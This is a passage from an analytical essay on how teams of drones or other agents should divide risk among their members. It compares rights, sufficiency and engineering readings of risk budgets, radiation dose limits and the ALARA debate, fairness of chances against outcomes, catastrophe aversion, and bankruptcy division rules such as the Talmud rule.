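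It is odd to draw such a line on expected harm. A line on money might be set at the point where people stop going hungry, but the fifth unit of expected harm is exactly as bad as the first, so nothing special happens at 4. Drawing the line there requires some other reason, such as that A's owner already accepts similar risks elsewhere.

Finally, the limit might be an engineering bound with no moral weight. Perhaps training became unstable above 4, or the motors need a service after four flights. Such a limit can't justify 4-2-0 to A's owner. With better motors, the engineer could raise it to 6 without asking anyone, and any argument for or against the resulting division would need another basis, such as a welfare function.

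| Reading of the limit | A at its limit, others with slack | A fifth flight by A, for more reward | No plan meets every limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Wrongs nobody | Only with consent | Stop, unless someone waives their right |
| Sufficiency | The gap doesn't matter | No, since A would bear too much | Keep as many members as possible within their limits, or keep the excess small |
| Engineering bound | Needs a separate justification | Yes, if the equipment allows it | Loosen whichever limit is most convenient |

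All three readings use the same formula, J_i(π) ≤ d_i, so nobody can tell from the code which one the designer had in mind.

### When no plan meets every limit

While the drones are on the ground, a plan with no flights meets every limit. But the limits can conflict with a task the team has to complete. Suppose a flood cuts off a village, and the team must make 14 flights to deliver medicine. There are enough slots for all 14, but the three budgets cover only 12.

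Both 6-4-4 and 5-5-4 exceed the limits by 2 units in total. 6-4-4 puts one drone 2 units over its limit and earns 46, while 5-5-4 puts two drones 1 unit over and earns 44. Someone who holds the sufficiency view therefore has to decide whether to count the drones that are over their limits or look at how far over each one is. An engineer who gives the limits no moral weight would choose 6-4-4 for its higher reward.

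Nozick's side constraints would forbid both plans, and the village would miss two deliveries unless an owner volunteered. Nozick left open whether such constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. Sometimes even stopping is impossible. If a storm catches all three drones in the air with 1 unit of budget left, and getting home uses 2, every option breaks a limit, so a rule that only forbids things gives no guidance.

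When no policy can meet the limits, the multipliers never stop growing, but training software will still settle on some division. In the flood example, a team trained with the usual update would keep shifting flights to whichever drone had the most reward left after its penalty. In the long run, all three multipliers would rise at the same rate. With equal step sizes, each drone would average 4.67 flights. If A's step size were twice the others', A would average 4.4 flights and B and C 4.8 each. Unless the designer had fixed an order beforehand, a technical setting, the step size, would determine which drones exceed their limits most.

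### Does every risk violate a right?

Nozick also raised the main difficulty for the rights reading. He asked how likely harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* recounts. If any probability is enough, A may never fly over a house and nobody may drive to work, because almost every act puts someone at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

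Allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would avoid paralysis, but it would also allow one person to be sacrificed for others, which the right was supposed to prevent.

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways to save the right. The first sets a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate the right. The second allows people to infringe the right if they compensate those they put at risk. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

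A safety budget is a threshold of this kind, and small risks that each fall below it can add up. Suppose each delivery team may expose a resident to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury per year. If a hundred teams fly over the same street and each imposes a risk of 1 in 20,000, every team stays below the threshold, but the resident faces a total risk of about 1 in 200. A threshold protects the resident only if it applies to the combined risk from all the teams.

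Compensation has different problems. The team would owe everyone under the route something for every flight, and it could not compensate anyone killed in a crash. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to risk causing more reparable harm than anyone could realistically repair. A team that could afford to replace one drone but not three would violate this principle by sending all three into the same storm.

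In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Hansson (2003) argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, two drivers who slightly endanger each other can both benefit from a system that lets people drive, so neither wrongs the other.

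This condition is stricter than an individual budget. If A flies four times in every shift and A's owner gets nothing in return, the exposure fails Hansson's test, even though A never goes over 4. If the owners share the earnings and the drones take turns at the heaviest work, it could pass. The test's weakness is that its result depends on how large the "system" is taken to be. If the system is only the drones, a resident who never orders a parcel gains nothing from it and could veto it. If it also includes roads, hospitals and power lines, nearly everyone gains, and the test rules out very little.

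*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) builds a theory on the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people who bear them. The right to be safe from others' risky conduct therefore has to leave other people room to act. This makes a total ban on imposing risks hard to defend, but it doesn't determine how much room each side gets.

T. M. Scanlon took a different approach in 1998, arguing that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so many small ones don't add up to outweigh a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped and in great pain in a television station's transmitter room, and a rescue would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue the technician however many people are watching. Similarly, slightly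 faster parcels for thousands of customers wouldn't justify letting a drone badly injure a person on the ground.

Scanlon asks what precautions people can reasonably demand of each other, because a principle against all risky conduct would restrict everyone's life too much. This test does not produce a numerical limit on risk.

Philosophers in this tradition, called contractualists, also disagree about whether to weigh a person's chance of injury or the injury itself. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends weighing the injury itself, but grants that this seems to forbid many valuable activities.

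### How radiation protection combines limits with other duties

Radiation protection is the most developed real system of personal risk limits. Nearly all national rules draw on the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that dates from 1928. ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) keeps three principles from earlier editions:

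1. Justification: a decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm.
2. Optimization: the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose should be as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors. This principle is widely known as ALARA.
3. Dose limits: no one's total dose from regulated sources should exceed a fixed figure. Medical treatment is exempt.

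The unit of dose is the sievert, which accounts for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of each organ. The ICRP's limit for workers is 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over five years, with at most 50 in any one year. For the public it is 1 mSv a year. A worker could receive 50 mSv in one year if the other four years add up to no more than 50.

The system assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, with no threshold below which it disappears, so even a dose below these limits carries some risk. The ICRP's 1990 recommendations therefore called a dose just under the limit "tolerable" and reserved "acceptable" for doses that optimization had already reduced. This counts against the sufficiency reading, because people below the limit still have a claim to further protection.

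Radiation dose limits look more like rights, since a manager may not exceed them in ordinary work however much the plant would benefit. But the same person has a limit of 20 millisieverts a year at work and 1 at home, which is hard to explain if the right belongs to the person. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical problems in radiation protection* lists this double standard among the field's main ethical issues. The usual defence is that workers agree to the risk and are paid for it.

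Optimization can produce very unequal doses. Suppose an experienced welder could repair a valve and receive 18 mSv. Three less experienced welders could share the job, but they would work more slowly and receive 8 mSv each, or 24 mSv in total. The plan with the lowest total dose gives all of it to the experienced welder and stays within the 20 mSv limit, much as A does all the flying when the drones minimize total risk.

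In the 1980s, the ICRP suggested putting a higher price on each unit of dose the more a person had already received, in line with the priority view. Hardly any country adopted the idea. The 1990 recommendations instead added dose constraints, which are lower ceilings for a single source or job. A constraint of 10 mSv on the valve repair would rule out the single welder. Such restrictions are meant to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes", according to the 2007 text reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*. Constraints narrow the range of doses but don't affect how planners divide doses below the ceiling.

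If no plan meets every limit in an emergency, the ICRP allows informed volunteers to exceed the limits to save lives or try to prevent a catastrophe. In the flood example, an owner who understood the risk could therefore offer extra flights, but the team couldn't simply assign them to the most productive drone.

### Spreading the dose over more people

A plant can meet individual limits by hiring more people. Suppose a repair involves a total dose of 600 mSv. A permanent crew of ten would receive 60 mSv each, which is over the limit. If the plant adds 50 temporary workers and everyone receives 10 mSv, everyone stays within the limit. At the usual rough estimate of a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, each person's added risk falls from 0.3% to 0.05%. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.03 if the total dose is unchanged. In practice both would probably rise, because newcomers work more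 slowly and each of them has to enter and leave the contaminated area.

American nuclear plants have used this method since the early 1970s. *Nuclear Janitors Risk Health and Safety* (Christy, 1984) describes thousands of temporary workers, known as "jumpers" or "glow-boys", who found leaks, welded and removed waste. Federal rules allowed them about ten times as much radiation as the general public, and critics asked whether such doses were necessary or socially justifiable.

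Spreading the dose makes individual risks more equal, which gives anyone who prioritises the heaviest burden a reason to favour it. Much of the objection concerns who is brought in to share the dose. ETUI-REHS, a European trade-union research institute, found that insecure workers made up 15% to 20% of staff at French nuclear subcontractors, and that 50% to 60% of these insecure workers did high-exposure jobs such as decontamination and scaffolding. French law bars them from the most dangerous areas, but the institute judged that the ban had very little effect.

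Workers may also not know how much risk they have taken. Shrader-Frechette (2007) calculates that American limits allow a yearly dose that can cause one extra cancer death per 400 workers. This matches the rough estimate above, since a 5% risk per sievert makes the risk from 0.05 sieverts 1 in 400. Shrader-Frechette argues that because the limits cover single sources or types of exposure, workers typically don't know their cumulative risk and so can't give informed consent. In *Workplace Pollution* (2001), Shrader-Frechette adds that hazard pay doesn't make up for weaker protection.

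A team of drones has the same loophole. Each new drone comes with its own risk budget of 4, so a team that is short of permitted risk can add drones instead of making its flights safer.

### The rules under review

The ICRP is revising its system and plans to publish new general recommendations around 2030. According to ICRP's *The System of Radiological Protection for the Next Generation*, the list of review topics is essentially complete, task groups are working through them, and simplification is a central aim. One question is how to judge which doses are tolerable and which protective measures are reasonable. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes both ideas as central to the system.

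The United States is moving faster and in a different direction. In May 2025, an executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that every dose carries some risk. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed to remove it too, and took comments until 31 August. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* that the commission expected to finish the rule within months.

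The proposal keeps the basic dose limits. For workers, the American limit is 50 mSv a year, because the NRC decided in 1991 not to adopt the ICRP's lower average. Below the limits, the proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which protective measures become stricter as doses pass set thresholds. It would also let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses over several years stayed within bounds.

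The NRC mainly objects that ALARA has no clear stopping point, so plants spend money reducing doses that are already tiny. In principle, setting a price on each unit of dose avoided could provide one. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) gives the example of $5,200 per person-rem (1 rem is 10 mSv). At that price, a $10,000 shield is worth buying if it saves 2 person-rem. This holds whether the shield spares one worker 20 mSv or 200 workers 0.1 mSv each, so a flat price like this one reduces the total dose without spreading it more equally.

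The commission also considered relying on limits alone, with a "go/no-go" check that doses stay below them, but rejected this because scientists have not agreed on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC accepts this science but abandons the principle based on it. Critics fear that doses will rise toward the limits. The NRC expects the remaining standards and industry practice to keep doses down, and existing plants may continue their current programmes.

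The drone example shows why the fear is reasonable. If every flight earns some reward and only the limit restrains A, A will keep flying until it reaches the limit. Nuclear plant operators have other reasons to keep radiation doses low, such as the plant's reputation and objections from staff, but a program that maximizes a team reward will stay below the limit only if its designers build in a reason to.

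### A limit, and a charge below it

A team's designers can combine a limit on each member's risk that no reward may override with a separate term that discourages unequal risk below that limit. The limit's own multiplier can't discourage this inequality, because it is zero whenever a member's risk is below the limit.

One suitable term is a penalty that rises with each flight a drone makes, like the price the ICRP suggested in the 1980s. Suppose a drone's first flight loses the team 0.8 points, its second 2.4, its third 4.0 and its fourth 5.6, with the penalty rising by 1.6 for each further flight. A's fourth flight would earn 5 points, less than the 5.6 it would lose, so A stops at three. B stops at two and C at one. Unlike a penalty on the gap between members, this one never rewards the team for sending C on a pointless flight.

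The table shows the best plan for six slots under each design, first with the usual earnings and then with A earning 20 per flight.

| Design | A earns 5 per flight | A earns 20 per flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of 4 only | 4-2-0 | 4-2-0 |
| Rising charge only | 3-2-1 | 6-0-0 |
| Both | 3-2-1 | 4-2-0 |

With the usual earnings, the charge lowers the team's reward from 26 to 22, and the limit makes no difference. When A's flights become very valuable, only the limit restrains A, because the charge is too weak. Since training with multipliers can end with an agent over its budget, the designers would also need to measure each drone's cost after training and ground the team if any drone is over its budget.

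## Should fairness be judged by chances or by outcomes?

A penalty that rises with each flight can even out the drones' risk, but when a drone crashes, its owner still bears the whole loss. Suppose a crash counts as 100 units of cost and each flight has a 1% chance of ending in one, so the expected cost is the usual 1 per flight. If every drone flies twice per shift, each owner has about a 2% chance of losing a drone. In about 94 shifts out of 100, nobody loses anything. In almost all the others, one owner loses a drone and the other two lose nothing.

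This plan is perfectly equal ex ante (by the owners' chances before the shift), but it is equal ex post (by what happened to each owner) only when nothing goes wrong. Budgets on expected cost can at most equalize chances. In this section, "burden" means the harm from a crash, and we specify whether we are counting a member's chance of that harm or the harm itself.

### A coin toss over who bears the loss

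Peter Diamond used the distinction between chances and outcomes in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi's theorem, which ranks plans by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His example concerned a benefit, but the same reasoning applies to a loss. Suppose a job is certain to wreck whichever drone does it, and two identical drones, A and B, have different owners. An owner's utility is 1 with an intact drone and 0 with a wreck. If the team sends A, its owner gets 0 and B's owner gets 1. If the team tosses a coin, each owner has an expected utility of 1/2. The expected total is 1 either way, so the two plans rank equally when the owners' utilities have equal weight. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both sides a "fair shake".

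Many people share this judgment. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall a shipwreck in 1841, after which a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at Holmes's trial said the crew should have drawn lots. A lottery gives people with equal rights an equal chance and stops the crew from choosing people they dislike.

The objection applies to more than sums. In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) trace the conflict to a condition called State Dominance, under which two plans are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. Whichever way the coin lands, one owner ends up with a wreck, just as when the team picks A. Anyone who prefers the coin toss must therefore reject this condition or find some difference between the outcomes.

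Harsanyi replied in 1975 that a planner should follow the same standards of rational choice as everyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because the example tests those standards. Harsanyi also asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the natural lottery that already gave people different genes and life histories. Few people would want to reshuffle everyone's genes at random, although that would also be a lottery.

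The same could apply to a team. If accidents of training make one of several identical drones the specialist in dangerous work, its owner has, in a sense, already lost a lottery. Epstein and Segal agree that natural chance can be as good as a lottery run by a planner, but they still think some lottery is better than none. Their theory doesn't specify how far in the past that lottery can be.

Epstein and Segal argue that the owners' claims are no longer equal after the first toss, so the team need not toss again when A loses. If it tossed again after every loss, it would never send anyone. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, the first unit of money adds 2 and the second adds 1. The planner wants the highest product of expected utilities, so it tosses a coin for the health and gives each person one unit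 of money. Each person's expected utility is 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2, for a product of 24. A planner who ignored the toss would now break the original plan and give the loser all the money, for a product of 10 × 3 = 30, but one who remembers that both people had the same chance of getting the health can keep to the plan.

John Broome's solution keeps State Dominance but describes the outcomes more fully. It treats "A crashes after a fair draw" and "A crashes because the team picked A" as different outcomes, since the second includes an unfairness that the first doesn't. The planner can count that unfairness as a harm and still maximize an expected sum.

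*Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that fairness means satisfying equal claims equally, "however large or small the amount may be". When only one person can have the good, giving each claimant an equal chance is the next fairest option. Wrecking both drones would also be perfectly fair by this standard, so a planner has to weigh fairness against other things.

Redescribing the outcomes is the most natural way to make sense of Diamond's judgment, but it needs some limits, because a planner who may redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any preference look consistent. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that there is some truth in this reply, but add that it doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes or whether this is possible without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which chances themselves can be good for people, so that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient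 than half the value of a kidney.

### Deciding with full information

The opposite view is that having had a chance does little for the person who lost. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of several medicines. In the table, 1 stands for full sight, 0.8 for a considerable impairment and 0.65 for a severe one. Heads and tails are equally likely.

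| Medicine | Heads (Adam, Bill) | Tails (Adam, Bill) | Average (Adam, Bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Gamble | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825, 0.825 |
| Favours Adam | 1, 0.65 | 1, 0.65 | 1, 0.65 |

The Pareto principle, applied to the children's chances, ranks the gamble above the equal medicine because the gamble gives both children a higher average outcome. Ex ante equality is consistent with that ranking, and it also ranks the gamble above the medicine that favours Adam. Ex post equality ranks the equal medicine first and the other two options as equally bad.

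The plan with more equal chances can have less equal outcomes. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) discusses an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which one plan gives two people 3 and 1 for certain, and the other tosses a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The coin toss gives each person the same expected amount, 2, but always leaves a gap of 4 between them, while the certain plan leaves a gap of 2.

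Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue for the equal medicine. They assume that Teresa would choose it over the medicine that favours Adam, because helping the worse-off child matters more to her than a slightly higher total. She knows that the gamble will leave Bill with 0.65 if the coin lands heads and Adam with 0.65 if it lands tails. She would choose the equal medicine if she knew the result, whichever it was, so she should also choose it without knowing. Each child's guardian would accept the gamble, but only because they don't know how the coin will land. If both guardians knew, one would refuse.

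The argument depends heavily on the assumption about Teresa. The product of the utilities is 0.65 for the unequal outcome and 0.64 for the equal one, so a planner who ranked outcomes by the Nash product would choose the gamble even with full information. The argument also doesn't apply if only one person is at risk, or if everyone wins or loses together, since Teresa's informed choice would then depend on the coin. It doesn't refute Diamond either, because Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve grant that if a fair chance makes losing less unfair, Teresa should include that in her description of the outcomes and may then prefer the gamble.

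The argument undermines the idea that a plan must be right because it improves everyone's odds. A team could truthfully tell each owner that a riskier plan raises that owner's expected earnings, even though the team knows the plan will ruin one of them.

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, turns the ex post view into a formula. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, and averages those levels over the outcomes. The table shows this calculation for two people, Ann and Bob, using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of their welfare levels. Each person's average welfare is 2 in every plan.

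| Plan | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Equally good equal levels | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both play safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| They share a gamble | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 and 0 | 2 |
| Only Ann gambles | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 2.83 and 0 | 1.41 |
| They take opposite gambles | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The formula gives a gamble that two people share the same score as playing safe, because the gamble never leaves one worse off than the other. It is therefore consistent with people's own attitude to risk when they are all in the same position, and penalizes only risks that produce inequality.

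The third row is harder to defend. Bob gets 2 whatever Ann does, yet his presence lowers the score of Ann's gamble. Only the dead have completely certain welfare, and Fleurbaey concedes that the formula would make choices about the future depend on how well off they were. For a team, last year's wrecks could affect whether A may take a risk tomorrow. Leaving past members out avoids this, but then the ranking of two plans can change just because time has passed.

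### One per cent each, separately or together

A drawback of the shared gamble is that everyone suffers a bad outcome at once. People often think this is the worst thing that can happen to a group. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that a preference for equal individual risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes.

Two drones are enough to show why. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of crashing and q the chance that both crash. One crash counts as a harm of 1 and two crashes as 2 + k, where k is the extra harm of losing both. The expected harm is then

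$$p_1+p_2+kq.$$

If the crashes are independent, the probability of a double crash, q, is p₁ × p₂. For a fixed total risk, this product is largest when the two risks are equal. Equalizing the risks therefore makes a double crash more likely, so someone averse to catastrophes (k above zero) must consider it worse. Someone who always prefers equal risks must have a k below zero, meaning they treat a second crash as less bad than the first.

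The table gives the figures for a total risk of 2%.

| Arrangement | A's risk | B's risk | No crash | One crash | Both crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A does the whole job | 2% | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| They fly separately | 1% | 1% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
| They fly together and share one fate | 1% | 1% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| A coin decides who does the whole job | 1% | 1% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

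The expected number of crashes is 0.02 in every row. Dividing the risk equally across separate flights makes a double crash possible, but the chance is only 1 in 10,000. Flying together makes it a hundred times more likely. If losing both drones does an extra harm of 10, the expected harm is 0.021 for separate flights and 0.12 for flying together.

The last row avoids Keeney's conflict because Keeney assumed independent risks, and the coin links them. Each drone has a 1% risk, but only one flies, so they never crash together. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend Keeney's result to linked risks. They prove that for two agents with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation always makes the distribution of losses more catastrophic. If a planner equalizes the risks and also lowers the correlation enough, catastrophes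 need not become more likely.

Individual budgets of 1% allow all three equal arrangements and give no reason to choose between them. The cap that Ono and Williams used, on the chance that at least one member fails, can even favour the arrangement in which both drones are lost together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure is 1% if the drones fly together, 1.99% if they fly separately and 2% with the coin toss, so a cap of 1.5% would allow only flying together. This is reasonable if the mission needs both drones, because losing the second then does no further harm, but not if either drone alone could keep a village supplied.

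Equality of outcomes also favours flying together, because then either both owners keep their drones or both lose them. It therefore conflicts with aversion to catastrophe, while equality of chances favours none of the three arrangements. For this reason, Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, treat equality of chances and equality of outcomes as separate goals, and their formula adds a third term for avoiding catastrophes.

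In a follow-up study, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, respondents compared the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a group of N people with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of them. Both options have the same expected number of deaths, but in a large group the independent risks leave about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that more than one person does. Most respondents showed an aversion to catastrophes.

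Fleurbaey suspects that this aversion comes from concern about further damage, such as danger to later generations, which a planner should count separately. That approach seems workable for teams of machines, because engineers can usually say what the team could no longer do after losing two drones at once, and they can record a joint loss as an additional harm with its own budget.

### Taking turns

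When drones are identical, a team can equalize their risk without losing reward by rotating the dangerous role. Suppose that every drone earns 3 per flight and the planning software always assigns four flights per shift to one drone, two to another and none to the third. If the drones rotate through these roles, each makes six flights in three shifts, and the team earns as much as before.

Drawing lots before each shift would also equalize the drones' chances, but over three shifts the flights would come out even only about 6% of the time. In one case out of nine, the same drone would get the four flights in all three shifts. Rotation equalizes the risk that the drones have actually run, though luck still determines which of them, if any, crash.

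The choice between judging by chances and judging by outcomes matters more for some harms than for others. With two flights per shift, an owner who replaces each wreck would have about 20 crashes in 1,000 shifts, give or take 4 or 5, so owners with equal chances end up with roughly equal losses. But someone who lives under the route can be killed only once, and when harm is rare and final like this, equal chances never lead to equal outcomes, however long the team operates.

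Rotation helps little when the members differ. With the original earnings, it loses as much reward as an even split. If A is the only drone with a thermal camera and the job needs one, no other drone can take its place. The team could have drawn lots to decide which drone got the camera, which would have given A's owner a fair chance of avoiding the role. But A would still run the risk on every later shift, and it is doubtful that one draw, perhaps years ago, can justify that indefinitely.

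Averaging over time can also hide periods of high risk. An average budget of 4 per shift allows A to make all six flights on two shifts and none on the third. A then has about a 6% chance of crashing on each of the two busy shifts, and the idle shift does not reduce that chance. The ICRP's limit for radiation workers combines a five-year average with a ceiling for any single year, and a team could similarly limit both the average over several shifts and the total for any single shift.

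The discount factor in the constrained Markov game creates a smaller problem. If each shift counts 90% as much as the one before, a drone that makes four flights, then two, then none has a discounted total of 5.8. Its teammates also make six flights each, but in a different order, and their totals are 5.24 and 5.22, so by this formula the drone that flies its busiest shift first bears the most risk.

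### Averaging before or after the welfare function

Designers of learning programs face the choice between chances and outcomes as a question about the order of two operations. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a program receives a separate reward for each user or goal. Let G be the list of total rewards, or returns, from one run, and W a welfare function. The program can maximize either

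$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[W(G)\big].$$

The formula on the left, the welfare of expected returns, averages each user's returns over many runs and then uses W to score how fair the averages are. The formula on the right, the expected welfare of returns, scores each run separately and then averages the scores. If W is a plain sum, the two are equal. If W is concave, as the geometric mean is, expected welfare can't be higher than the welfare of expected returns, as Fan and colleagues point out.

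*Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* (Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game in which the formulas give different results. Two agents each choose action a or b, and their choices determine the returns for two objectives, such as deliveries to two types of household. If both choose b, the returns are 5 and 5. If both choose a, they are 1 and 1. If the agents choose differently, one objective gets 11 and the other 0. The table adds a third policy to the two in the paper and uses the geometric mean as W.

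| Policy | Average returns | Welfare of the averages | Average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both always choose b | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A shared coin decides who chooses a | 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Each chooses a 10% of the time, independently | 5.05, 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.06 |

The shared coin scores highest of these policies on the left-hand formula, although in every run one type of household gets nothing. If the agents can't share a coin, they would choose the third policy under this formula, because no independent policy scores higher. That policy raises both averages by 1%, but in 18% of runs one type of household gets nothing.

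Expected welfare has its own drawback, which Chouaki and colleagues also demonstrate. Suppose one policy always gives two users 10 each, while another gives them either 0 and 20 or 20 and 2, with equal probability. The second policy gives the first user an average of 10 and the second user an average of 11, so on average it is better for one and no worse for the other. But its expected welfare is only 3.2, compared with 10 for the first policy. As in the case of Adam and Bill, a rule that judges outcomes can reject a plan that the users would have no reason to oppose if they looked only at their averages.

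The exact form of W matters more in the right-hand formula. The product of two returns and its square root, the geometric mean, always rank certain outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose a program must choose between a certain return of 2 for each user and a gamble with an equal chance of giving both users 4 or both users 0. The geometric mean averages 2 for either option, but the product averages 8 for the gamble and 4 for the certain outcome. A program that maximized the average product would therefore take the gamble, and would favor risking shared disasters as long as the shared successes were large enough. The geometric mean avoids this and fits Fleurbaey's formula exactly.

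Chouaki and colleagues' method, Dec-EUPG, relies on memory, as Fan and colleagues' algorithm does. It gives each agent a running total of the returns so far. After each run, the method makes each agent's actions more likely in proportion to the welfare of the whole run's returns. In a simulated delivery task, the agents learned to divide supplies about as fairly as a single program that controlled them all. A version in which each agent tracked only its own contribution was just as fair and more efficient. The three-page paper gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the differences is unclear.

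Before using expected welfare, a designer has to decide how long a run is. Suppose that three identical drones, each with a budget of 4 units per shift, rotate through 4-2-0, and that welfare is the product of their unspent budgets. If each shift is a run, the rotation scores 0 every time, because one drone always uses its whole budget. If a run lasts three shifts, each drone uses 6 of its 12 units, so the rotation scores 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, the same as if every drone flew twice per shift. Engineers often set the length of a run for technical reasons, such as when the simulator resets, and their choice can determine whether taking turns counts as perfectly fair or as unfair in every run.

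## How could members or their owners settle the division themselves?

So far, a designer has chosen how to divide the risk, sometimes unknowingly, such as by setting the length of a simulated run. The drones' owners could instead decide themselves by submitting claims, bargaining, trading or voting. In this section, "burden" means the risk a member faces.

Suppose each owner keeps what their own drone earns, and the team has a pooled budget of 6 units of risk. A's owner has orders for 6 flights, B's for 3 and C's for 1. Together they claim 10 units, 4 more than the budget allows.

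### Dividing a budget that is too small

Economists call this a bankruptcy problem, because creditors face the same difficulty when debts exceed an estate. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, surveys the rules for solving it. Four of them would divide the drones' budget like this:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
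| Proportional | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Equal awards | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 21 |
| Equal losses | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 27 |
| Talmud | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 25 |

The proportional rule gives every owner 60% of their claim. Equal awards gives everyone the same amount, here 2.5, or their full claim if that is less. The proportional rule treats each dollar of debt as equally worthy of payment, as Schecter (2012) explains in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, whereas equal awards treats each creditor as equally worthy. Equal losses takes the same amount off every claim, here 1.5, but never more than the whole claim. The medieval scholar Maimonides applied equal awards to estates, and ruled that bidders who backed out of an auction should share the seller's loss equally.

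The Talmud rule comes from a puzzle about 1,800 years old in the Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law, which divides an estate among creditors with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, each gets a third of it. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. Commentators struggled for centuries to find one principle behind all three answers. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found it in the 1980s in another passage, about two people holding a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second concedes half to the first and they split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

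Aumann and Maschler proved that for any set of claims, exactly one division treats every pair of creditors this way. Drones A and B get 5.5 units between them. B's owner wants only 3, so 2.5 go to A without dispute. They split the other 3 equally, so A gets 4 and B gets 1.5. In effect, the rule equalizes gains until the budget covers half of all claims, and equalizes losses after that. Aumann and Maschler connect this with a Talmudic principle that "more than half is like the whole". A lender who expects to recover less than half of a debt sees any payment as a gain, while one who expects more sees any shortfall as a loss.

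Owners can manipulate some of these rules. Under equal awards, A's owner could split the claim of 6 between two companies claiming 3 each and get 3.33 units instead of 2.5. Under equal losses, B's and C's owners could merge their claims and together get 2 units instead of 1.5. Neither method works under the proportional rule, but A's owner could invent orders and claim 12 flights, which would raise A's share from 3.6 to 4.5. A team that used these rules would therefore need proof of what each member requires, similar to the contracts creditors can show.

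In an experiment by Gächter and Riedl that Thomson describes, people judging division problems tended to favour proportional division, but people negotiating over their own payments ended up closer to equal awards. In another experiment, people favoured more proportional divisions for investors in a bankrupt firm and more equal ones for pensioners. These studies concerned money, and it isn't obvious whether people would see a safety budget as more like an investment or a pension.

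### When the claim is a burden

All of this assumes that owners want their drones to fly. If the six flights are instead unpaid and dangerous, and drones A, B and C can make at most 6, 3 and 1 of them, equal awards changes from the worst rule for A's owner to the best, because A flies only 2.5 times. C, whose owner did best before, now has to make as many flights as it can.

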